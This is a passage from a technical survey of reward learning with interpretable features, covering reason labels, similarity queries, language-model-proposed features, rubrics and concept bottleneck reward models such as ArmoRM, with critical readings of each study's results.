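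The researchers then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of question, and the results agreed with the simulations. Those who compared options feature by feature found the task harder and took longer than those who gave only overall preferences. People who also described their reasons reported no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. This is odd, because they also had to answer everything the feature-by-feature group did. Describing a preference may feel more natural, as Peng and colleagues suggest, but with only 12 people in each group, chance differences between people could have affected the result.

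A more important limitation is that the researchers gave participants reward functions to use instead of their own preferences, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The participants' explanations were probably accurate because they could read the relevant features off a sheet, which people who judge a chatbot's answers can't do.

Swapping feature values is also harder in text. A program cannot easily swap the toxicity of two answers while leaving everything else unchanged, as it can with the weights of two mushrooms.

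### Training on reason labels

A neural network can learn from reasons without a model of how people select them. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated off-road robot. Annotators compared two drives between the same points and ticked reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. One network learned both to score drives and to predict the reasons for preferring them, using the loss

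L = L_preference + 0.2 L_reason + 0.001 L_regularisation.

The last term penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. It needs no extra labels from people.

The reasons influence the reward only indirectly. The network computes both the score and the predicted reasons from its single hidden layer, so learning to predict "safe clearance" encourages that layer to represent clearance. But the network could predict every reason correctly and still base its score on something else.

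The team collected 350 comparisons and trained driving policies on a mixture of the task's reward and the learned reward. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, preferred its drives. "Low" and "high" refer to weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the learned reward.

| Training of the reward | Success, low weight | Success, high weight | Preferred, low weight | Preferred, high weight |
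|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with preferences alone. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well in all four columns, and adding reasons to it raised success only at the low weight, though the combination kept the robot farthest from obstacles at both weights. The reasons may therefore have worked partly by stabilising a network trained on little data, which a simple penalty can also do. The experiment is too small to settle this, with four test scenes and three annotators.

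### Asking which behaviours are alike

Somebody who cannot list the relevant features may still recognise that two movements are alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three paths and asked them to pick the two most similar. A network φ then learns to place the similar pair close together and the odd one out farther away. If A and P are the similar pair, N is the third path, and d is the squared distance between two paths' features, the loss is

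max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when N is farther from A than P is by at least the margin α. The method adds the same loss with A and P swapped, because the two are interchangeable.

These answers can show which features to ignore as well as which ones matter. If two paths differ only in their distance from a bowl that the owner ignores, the owner will call them alike, and the network learns to give them similar features. If asked which of the two paths they preferred, the owner would choose nearly at random. The features can also be used for several rewards, because two people can agree that a pair of paths is alike even if one likes both and the other likes neither.

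The answers do not identify individual features, though, because the loss depends only on distances, and rotating the whole feature space leaves every distance unchanged. Closeness and tilt could therefore end up mixed across several of the network's outputs. Rotations are a smaller set of transformations than the invertible matrices that preference comparisons allow, but they still prevent anyone from picking out a feature for the laptop.

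The simulations compared features learned from similarity questions with features learned from preference comparisons, features learned by compressing and reconstructing the paths, and an untrained network. In a small grid world, similarity questions gave the best features. On a simulated arm, where 2,037 numbers describe each path, they gave no advantage with 100 questions but beat every alternative with 1,000. The untrained network often did better than the features learned from preferences, probably because those features reflected spurious correlations. In the grid world, dividing the same number of preference comparisons among 50 simulated people instead of ten produced worse features. This is a practical exception to Barreto and colleagues' bound, which implies that it is best to use as many raters as possible. Here each simulated person had a separate reward network, trained on very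 few comparisons.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, and the researchers trained one shared set of features on all their answers. Those features predicted the true ones, height above the table and closeness to the laptop, about twice as well as an untrained network did. They also improved predictions of each person's preferences, but by much less than in simulation. Leaving out a person's similarity answers barely changed the predictions for that person, so a household might be able to use features that other people have taught.

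Some participants struggled when the paths differed in both features at once. The three paths from the coffee example show why. If closeness, height and tilt count equally, the squared distance between the two paths around the laptop is 0.49, because one cup is level and the other tilted. The squared distance between the two level paths is 0.68, because one passes over the laptop. The owner would therefore pair the two paths around the laptop. If tilt counted twice as much, the squared distance between those paths would rise to 1.96, and the owner would pair the level paths instead. So the owner can't answer without first deciding how much each feature matters, a decision the method was supposed to leave for later. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that they had told participants about the two features beforehand, so the study does not show what people would have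 noticed unprompted.

### Aligning what a robot sees

The methods so far gave the robot accurate positions or ready-made features. A robot that works from camera images must also learn which parts of the image matter. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, started with an image network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted its last layer, which outputs 32 features for each frame. They used rankings of three videos from best to worst. The network learns features in which the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst is:

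P = σ(d(best, worst) − d(best, second)).

The method measures the distance d between two videos using optimal transport, which matches their frames so as to minimize the total distance between the features of matched frames. The same calculation gives the reward, which is high when the robot's frames closely match those of a preferred demonstration. The method learns no separate reward weights, so the rankings are used only to learn the features.

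The team tested this in simulation, where a simulated user wanted a robot arm to push two objects to a goal together. With 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as an arm trained on the true reward. The alternatives succeeded about 10% of the time. One of them learned a reward directly from the same rankings, and its network responded to irrelevant parts of the image. That comparison is uneven because the new method also used ten expert demonstrations to compute its reward. But several other alternatives used the same kind of reward with different image features and also failed, so the improved features were essential. With only 25 rankings, the arm succeeded about 45% of the time. Features learned from videos of one arm also worked on a different model of arm without further training.

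Preferences are an imperfect measure of similarity. Two videos can be equally bad for different reasons, and the second-best video may be less similar to the best one than a lower-ranked video is. The rankings also reflect one person's current preference, so the network may discard a feature that the person ignores in this task but needs in the next. Similarity questions are meant to preserve such features.

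The 2023 experiments used no human answers. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a real robot arm with real people, using tasks such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edge to avoid crushing them. They learned the features from 20 human rankings, then used the resulting reward to generate many more rankings for training the arm. The method needed a fifth of the usual human preference data. This matters because collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day.

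### When the teaching is wrong

People can give the wrong reason for a choice. Basu and colleagues simulated users whose reasons ranged from perfect to random, and found that the robot learned about as well with random reasons as it did from comparisons alone. A consistently wrong reason does more harm. If the owner in the earlier example has the true weights but names height, the probability of the true weights falls from 50% to 12%. None of the experiments by Basu, Peng, Nayak and their colleagues tested people who were confidently mistaken about their own motives.

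Suppose a rater says they chose an answer because it was honest, when they actually chose it for its length. A model that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant will ignore length and predict the rater's next choice badly. It might still be closer to what the rater wants, if the rater values honesty and was swayed by length without noticing. Choices and stated reasons are both evidence, and the methods described here provide no way to decide which to trust when they conflict.

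Feature traces avoid this problem, but the network may learn the wrong feature from them. As the owner guides the hand away from the laptop, the elbow and shoulder move as well, and their positions can change in step with the hand's closeness to the laptop. The network may then learn to track the elbow instead. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks given all of them frequently picked up such correlations. Bobu and colleagues kept only the 27 position numbers and the hand's orientation. Even then, two of the six features became significantly worse: closeness to a person, and closeness to a laptop in a new place. The network learned the finer structure of the feature for two objects only when it received just the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects.

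In one test, the robot chose its own inputs. It trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time and, on average, repaired the two damaged features, but a wrong pick made a feature worse. The alternative is to ask the owner which inputs are relevant, but this requires the owner to know more.

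A robot could also check a taught feature before using it. Bobu and colleagues suggest two checks but did not test them. The robot could measure whether the enlarged feature set now explains the owner's feedback, or it could show the owner the behaviour that the feature produces. A feature that follows the elbow could pass the first check, because the elbow probably also moved during the owner's push. The second check would expose it only if the robot showed the owner what it would do if the laptop were somewhere else.

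## Features written by language models

Teaching a robot takes effort, and the teacher has to know what the robot is missing. But much of what people want from a robot that carries coffee is common knowledge that appears throughout the text language models learn from. A language model can therefore propose the features, so the person's demonstrations or comparisons only have to determine the weights.

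*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a system built on this principle. The robot starts with a single feature, its distance from the goal. It fits the weights to the owner's demonstrations and works out the best path under the resulting reward. GPT-4o then receives that path, one of the demonstrations, a description of the scene and a list of the robot's current features. GPT-4o names one feature that explains why the demonstration is better and writes code to compute it from the raw state. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights, and repeats these steps until its path is close enough to the demonstration. On the coffee desk, the robot's first path might run straight over the laptop while the owner's goes around it, so the model would probably name distance from the laptop.

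The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm with a coffee cup, leaving out one feature at a time. The table gives the true reward of the robot's path after they moved objects in the scene, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

| Method | Laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
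| Model also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

A reward learned from the raw state was at best barely better than a random path. When the language model listed features without seeing the two paths, it tended to include many irrelevant ones, so the contrast between the paths matters as well as the model's general knowledge. ALGAE had no real advantage for keeping away from the person. ALGAE also had some help in the tests, because the robot used the true features to decide when its path was close enough, and it would not have the true features with a real owner.

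### Editing features from a correction

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a system called FLEX that can also broaden or remove them. The person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then makes up to three edits, in a fixed order:

1. **Add.** The model judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they do not, it names a new feature, here distance from the laptop, and writes code for it.
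2. **Generalise.** The model states the purpose of the correction, which is to protect electronics from spills. Each object in the scene has a list of properties, and the laptop's include "metal" and "electronic". The model picks the property that fits the purpose and rewrites the feature to cover every object that has it.
3. **Mask.** The model decides for each feature separately whether it is still relevant, and removes distance from the bowl.

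Demonstrations then determine the weights. The correction does not directly affect them, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would not increase the weight on that feature.

The first experiment used simulated robots on a grid, with a scenario for each combination of edits. In the kitchen version, the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove" should generalise to all heat sources, and a fridge was irrelevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* compares FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and masks the irrelevant ones, and with a single prompt for a complete new list. The scores use the same 0 to 1 scale.

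| Edits needed | ALGAE | Masking a long list | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

These scenarios favour FLEX, because its designers built them around its three edits. The single prompt is the fairest comparison, since it could make any edit, but its results were erratic. Irrelevant features did varying amounts of harm. ALGAE scored 1.00 when it only had to add the stove feature, and 0.59 when the list also contained the irrelevant fridge feature. When the stove was already in the list, the fridge lowered ALGAE's score only slightly.

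The researchers also ran each edit separately 105 times. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one. A later correction can fix some of them by removing a feature that an earlier one added by mistake.

A second experiment used a simulated arm and sequences of five corrections. In the coffee sequence, the user first asks the robot to go near a bowl and later says to ignore it. Then a phone appears beside the laptop. A robot that knows only about the laptop will avoid both, so the user sees nothing to correct, and the missing phone feature becomes apparent only when someone removes the laptop. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as spurious features accumulated.

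In the user study, 12 people typed corrections for simulated robots that used FLEX, ALGAE or the long list. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding what they wanted, and leaving other behaviour unchanged. The difference between FLEX and the long list was significant only for understanding. The researchers then combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Nobody corrected the real arm while it was moving. The participants worked from assigned preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, which are the kind that a language model would predict.

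### Using an instruction to rule things out

A language model can also pick out the parts of a scene that matter, without writing any new features. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge which object types and colours were relevant to an instruction. They blanked out everything else in the image and trained a robot to imitate demonstrations from what remained. In a study with 18 people, this worked about as well as having people select the relevant features by hand and took far less of their time. However, the method doesn't learn a reward, and the robot can't see a relevant object if the model leaves it out.

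*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of judgement to reward learning in a gentler way. The robot learns one network for many preferences, with the instruction as an extra input. In principle, the network could learn from the instruction which parts of the state to ignore. But if a person happens to be standing behind the laptop in every demonstration of "stay away from the laptop", a reward based on the person's position fits the demonstrations as well as one based on the laptop's position, and including the instruction as an input doesn't rule it out.

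Masked IRL therefore asks GPT-4o for a mask m, which has a 1 for each relevant number in the state and a 0 for each irrelevant one. During training, it adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise added to its jth number. The total loss is the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations plus λL_mask, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

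If the reward is linear and the jth number has weight w_j, the noise changes the reward by |w_j|/2 on average. The loss therefore penalizes the absolute weights of only the irrelevant numbers. In the example, rewards based on the person's position and the laptop's position fit the demonstrations equally well, but only the first is penalized. If GPT-4o wrongly marks something as irrelevant, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still overcome the penalty. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would make that impossible.

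In simulation, Masked IRL consistently matched or beat the network that only received the instruction, which needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen paths and the best available ones was 45% smaller for Masked IRL than for the instruction-only network. With perfect masks the gap was 59% smaller, so errors in the masks still hurt performance.

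Vague instructions make those errors more common. In tests where a single feature mattered, GPT-4o kept everything relevant when the instructions were clear, but about a fifth of what it kept was irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", nearly half was irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction, for example as "stay away from the table". Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. Using the completed instructions reduced the irrelevant share to about 30%, but the masks missed 12% of what was relevant instead of 9%.

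### Scoring text on named features

A language model can score chatbot answers on properties that no hand-written program could compute. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 such features, including factuality, readability, level of detail and repetitiveness, and has a language model score each answer on each one. It adds length as a fourteenth feature and fits the weights to people's choices by logistic regression. This is the linear reward w·φ with the language model supplying φ. Fixing the features in advance removes the freedom to replace them with their sums and differences, which made learned features hard to interpret.

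Fourteen weights take little data to learn. Two such models trained on separate sets of comparisons agreed closely once each set had more than 500, while ordinary reward models needed far more. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2, rather than a person, compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16. With one set of conversations, the fourteen-weight model's pick won 74% of the time, against 59% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network, Flan-T5. With questions from Stack Exchange, the win rates were 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 gave better scores than Flan-T5, which raised the fourteen-weight model's win rates to 81% and 67%.

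One of the most heavily weighted features was "helpfulness", which comes close to restating the question of which answer is better, so its weight gives little insight into what people value. The researchers also supplied the feature list themselves and left discovering features with a language model to future work.

### From choices to written criteria

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover such a list from choices people have already made between answers. For each comparison, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each one favors the answer that people chose. It then discards principles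 that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices, and ranks the rest.

The researchers tested the principles on comparisons not used to write them. With ordinary human choices, GPT-4o did about as well without the constitution as with it, because it already shared most of the raters' preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in the data. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 other reversed comparisons. The principles clearly carried information about the choices, but this is easiest to show with choices that very few people would make.

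More recent methods produce rubrics, which are sets of criteria for a judge to apply. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, check each criterion against the comparison it came from. Suppose a rater prefers the short, frank answer about the business plan to the long, flattering one. The language model might first propose "prefer the answer that goes into more depth". A judge that applies only this criterion picks the flattering answer, so the model revises the criterion to "prefer the answer that identifies the plan's main risks". The judge now picks the frank answer, and the revised criterion is added to a pool with those from other comparisons.

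Many criteria in the pool say nearly the same thing in different words. To select a varied set, the method turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and computes

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n)),

where the columns of E are the vectors, n is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance. With vectors of length 1 and ε² = 0.1, one criterion gives C = 1.20. Adding an unrelated one raises C to 1.79, but adding a copy of either then lowers it to 1.75. The method keeps adding the criterion that raises C the most, and stops when the gain becomes too small. It needed 70 comparisons to arrive at about 60 criteria, which it organised under five headings. To evaluate two new answers, the judge reads the whole rubric and picks one.

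On RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, the small open model Qwen3-8B picked the right answer 80.9% of the time with this rubric. A reward model built on the same network and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences can be compressed into very little data. However, Qwen3-8B already scored about 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 comparisons account for only 6.5 points. The benchmark covers general chat, reasoning, coding and safety, and does not measure how well the criteria would predict further choices by the raters who supplied the 70 comparisons.

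The rubric has no numerical weights, so if one answer is more candid and the other clearer, the judge decides which quality matters more, and the person's feedback no longer sets the trade-off directly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also leaves this decision to a judge, then gives a fixed positive reward to the answer the judge prefers and a fixed negative reward to the other. A rubric can still use explicit weights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a simple rubric reward as w·φ, where a language model typically scores the criteria.

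In experiments for *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it wrote its own rubrics. C2 instead trains on both helpful and misleading rubrics. After this training, Qwen3-8B did as well as an ordinary reward model given rubrics by a model four times Qwen3-8B's size. A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the chatbot changes during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore draws new criteria from comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, which lets the reward gain features during training. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

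### When the proposed features are wrong

A language model's suggestions reflect what people in general care about. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the model's priors match the behaviour the person wants, and FLEX has the same weakness with personal or counterintuitive preferences. A person can overcome this by stating the preference, as when the user asked the robot to go near the bowl. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) used the model to infer unstated preferences from the person's behaviour and queried the person when the inference was uncertain. Like Merker and colleagues' filter, though, this method may miss an unusual concern such as the heirloom bowl.

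A judge with strong preferences of its own may fail to apply even the right criteria. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the reversed choices, it predicted those choices no better than chance. They also wrote constitutions for two users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each constitution helped predict its own user's choices but not the other user's. This is only weak evidence that the method captures individual taste, because they tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it.

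A feature's level of generality is also partly a guess. *GIFT* (2026) uses the purpose inferred from demonstrations to extend a robot's reward to new objects, and it outperformed simpler measures of similarity on more than 50 new objects. But language models varied unpredictably in how abstractly they described the purpose. "Protect electronics" and "protect valuables" both explain a detour around a laptop, but only the second would also protect an heirloom bowl.

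A feature can have the right name and still measure the wrong thing. The prompt for FLEX includes sample code for a distance feature, which measures how far the robot's hand intrudes into a zone of radius 0.4 around each matching object and averages the results. If the language model writes an electronics feature this way and the laptop is the only device, each moment the hand spends directly above it adds 0.4 to the feature. If there is also a phone and a calculator elsewhere on the desk, the same moment adds only 0.13. With the feature's weight unchanged, the two extra devices reduce the penalty for carrying coffee over the laptop by two-thirds.

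The scores in the compositional preference models are similarly easy to misread. A high score on the feature "fail-to-consider-context" presumably means that an answer does consider the context. In the examples that Go and colleagues give for the GPT-3.5 version, a correct answer about the Mona Lisa scores 2.6 on this feature, and one that names the wrong painter scores −0.2. The feature had the largest weight in the Flan-T5 version, and that weight was positive, so a reader who saw only the names and weights would wrongly conclude that people like answers that ignore the context.

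Finally, a criterion can predict the choices without having caused them. In the business-plan example, "prefer the shorter answer" would have passed the same check as the criterion about risks, because the frank answer was also shorter. Findeis and colleagues concede that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well and that none can be shown to be the one the raters used. They still consider an undesirable principle worth investigating if it fits the data. For example, "select the response that is overly lengthy" matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied in two large data sets.

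Xie and colleagues propose measuring each criterion's contribution by removing it and seeing how much accuracy falls. This identifies redundant criteria, but not which criteria caused the rater's choices. If brevity and frankness always go together, removing either one won't reduce accuracy, even if frankness determined every choice. Separating them would require asking the rater to choose between a long, frank answer and a short, flattering one. Neither method involves collecting such comparisons, because both start from choices that people have already made.

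## Reward models built on named concepts

Rubrics and compositional preference models rely on a language model to decide how honest or readable an answer is. A reward model can instead learn such qualities from labelled examples. Each quality is then a concept, meaning a named feature that people can understand and label. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from its input, then predicts its output from those concepts alone. In a reward model for a chatbot, the input is a prompt with an answer, the concepts might be honesty and warmth, and the output is the reward.

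Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this older idea into a general method for neural networks. The model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g predicts k concepts from the input x, and f predicts the output from the concepts. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept's labels. One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Many variants followed, and a survey of the field, *What's in the Bottle* (2026), covers two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

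### Training the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train f and g:

- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels. In use, however, f receives g's predictions.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising L_output + λL_concepts. A λ near zero gives an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives the sequential method.

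| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did reduce it somewhat on the birds. On the X-rays, the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. The list of X-ray concepts was close to complete because radiologists use those concepts to assign the arthritis grade, but nobody has such a list for what makes a chatbot answer good.

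The saving in data has the same source as the advantage of known features in reward learning. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear case in which the output depends on d inputs only through k concepts. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's avoidable error is at most

(kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times the ordinary model's, where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the output labels and the concept labels. With ten concepts, 4,096 inputs and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the output labels, this comes to 9%. If the concept labels are as noisy as the output labels, it rises to 50%, and the concept labels cost money too.

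Concepts can also protect against spurious features. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Many species share a concept like black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was less useful to g for predicting them. This works only if the concepts are less correlated with the spurious feature than the output is. If raters find long answers more honest, a concept called honesty will also depend on length.

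### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one and recomputes the output. A radiologist who recognizes that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value and see how the grade changes. In the X-ray test, correcting two concepts per image reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from recorded labels, not from a radiologist working with the model.

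An intervention changes a number inside the model to test how much the output depends on it. The result does not show that bone spurs cause arthritis or that making an answer more honest would please the rater.

How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, the independent version did best, because its f had learned from true values. When they set λ to 0.01 in joint training on the X-rays, g's concepts drifted from their labels, and corrections slightly increased the error. Interventions also helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, though both were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, which is a concern for reward models because they are usually linear in their concepts.

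*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the standard design also treats the concepts as independent once the input is known. So if a rater corrects an answer's honesty score, the factuality score does not change, and the rater has to correct that as well.

### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the method to chatbot rewards. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

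r(x, y) = w(x)·c(x, y).

This is the usual linear reward, with concept scores c as the features, and a second network computes the weights w from the prompt. Honesty can then count for more in a response about a business plan than in a limerick.

The model predicts a normal distribution for each concept score, with a mean and a variance. When it compares two answers, it subtracts the means and adds the variances. If two honesty scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the first answer's mean is also 0.5 higher, there is an 84% chance that the first answer is more honest.

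Suppose that for the business-plan prompt the weights are 2 for honesty and 1 for warmth. The reward model estimates that the first answer is 0.5 more honest and 0.4 less warm than the second. The reward difference is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65 that a rater prefers the first answer. Then somebody notices that the first answer's blunt tone hides an invented market figure, and corrects the honesty difference to −0.3. The reward difference becomes 2 × (−0.3) − 0.4 = −1, and the probability falls to 0.27.

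In practice, a person could not easily supply the −0.3. Laguna and colleagues train the concepts on labels that record only which of two answers is better on one concept. A person's correction would also be a comparison, such as "the second answer is more honest", and software would have to turn it into a number. Koh and colleagues faced this problem with the birds and used a value near the top or bottom of the range seen in training.

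### Which label to buy next

Ten concepts mean ten possible labels for every pair of answers, on top of the preference itself. Laguna and colleagues therefore had the model choose which labels to collect, 320 at a time, and compared four rules:

- **Random choice.**
- **Variance.** Choose the concept difference with the largest predicted variance.
- **Influence.** Choose the label whose concept would change the predicted reward difference most if its value were fixed, plus 0.1 times the variance.
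- **Expected information gain.** Choose the label whose answer should reduce the model's uncertainty the most.

For the last rule, let p be the probability that the first answer is better on the concept, and H the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The gain is

H(average p) − average H(p),

with the averages taken over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain negative or zero.)

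This can give a different result from the variance rule. Suppose the honesty difference between two answers is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and the warmth difference equally likely to be −1 or 1, with p = σ(difference). The variance is 4 for honesty and 1 for warmth, so the variance rule selects the honesty label. But that label would yield only 0.01 bits, because the first answer is almost certainly more honest in either case. The warmth label would yield 0.16 bits, because the sign of the difference determines which answer is more likely to be labeled warmer.

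The experiment used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models. GPT-4o compared the answers on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Laguna and colleagues trained the reward model with five random seeds under each rule. Concept accuracy rose fastest with expected information gain, followed by the influence rule, while the variance rule made little difference. Accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same under all four rules.

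Better concept labels made the scores match their names more closely but did not improve the model's predictions of which answer people prefer. As the invertible-matrix argument implies, a model can predict preferences well even if its honesty score partly measures warmth, so developers have to measure concept accuracy separately. To be worth collecting, concept labels also need to provide some other benefit, such as letting people correct the reward, which Laguna and colleagues did not test.

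No human labellers took part either. The researchers computed the "preferences" as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's scores for the ten concepts, so no relevant feature could be missing. When they replaced the Llama 2 network that encodes the text with Llama 3, extra concept labels hardly helped. They suspect that Llama 3's training data already included UltraFeedback.

### ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented ArmoRM, a better-known model with a similar structure, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an existing reward model built on Llama 3 8B and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code style. The ratings are absolute scores from eight data sets, so they preserve how much better one answer is than another. With preference labels, a pair of answers scored 1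 and 5 would look the same as a pair scored 2 and 3.

A separate gating network, trained on roughly a million preference comparisons, maps each prompt to 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. These constraints make the weights easy to read as shares, but they also prevent the model from penalising complexity when the user wants a simple answer, because the lowest weight it can give complexity is zero.

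Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity,

with λ_i chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If helpfulness tends to rise by 0.4 for each unit of verbosity, λ_i is about 0.4. As with other length corrections, the bias may return once a chatbot trains against the reward.

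ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gain over the starting model was on hard chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8. The named ratings may not explain these gains, because training the gating network also added a large amount of preference data, and Wang and colleagues do not report results that separate the two effects.

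Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM because some of its concepts repeat each other, the labels are spread unevenly over the data sets, the frozen network had already been trained on the same preference data, and nobody measured whether the concept scores were accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first two points. They kept HelpSteer's "correctness" separate from UltraFeedback's "truthfulness" because 200 human annotators had rated the first and GPT-4 the second, under different instructions. The duplicates make the weights harder to interpret, since a model that relies heavily on helpfulness can show two moderate weights on two helpfulness scores. The list also includes an "overall score" and an "overall quality" rating. When a reward depends mainly on these, the bottleneck doesn't explain which specific qualities produced it.

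Low-quality concept scores can also make the reward less reliable. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines attribute ratings with an ordinary reward score. The ratings made it harder for a chatbot to raise its score on unfamiliar prompts without improving its answers, but low-quality ratings limited the whole system's performance. Since attribute labels are expensive, the paper proposes relying on plentiful preference comparisons. It proves that a high overall score guarantees a minimum attribute score if the two are positively correlated.

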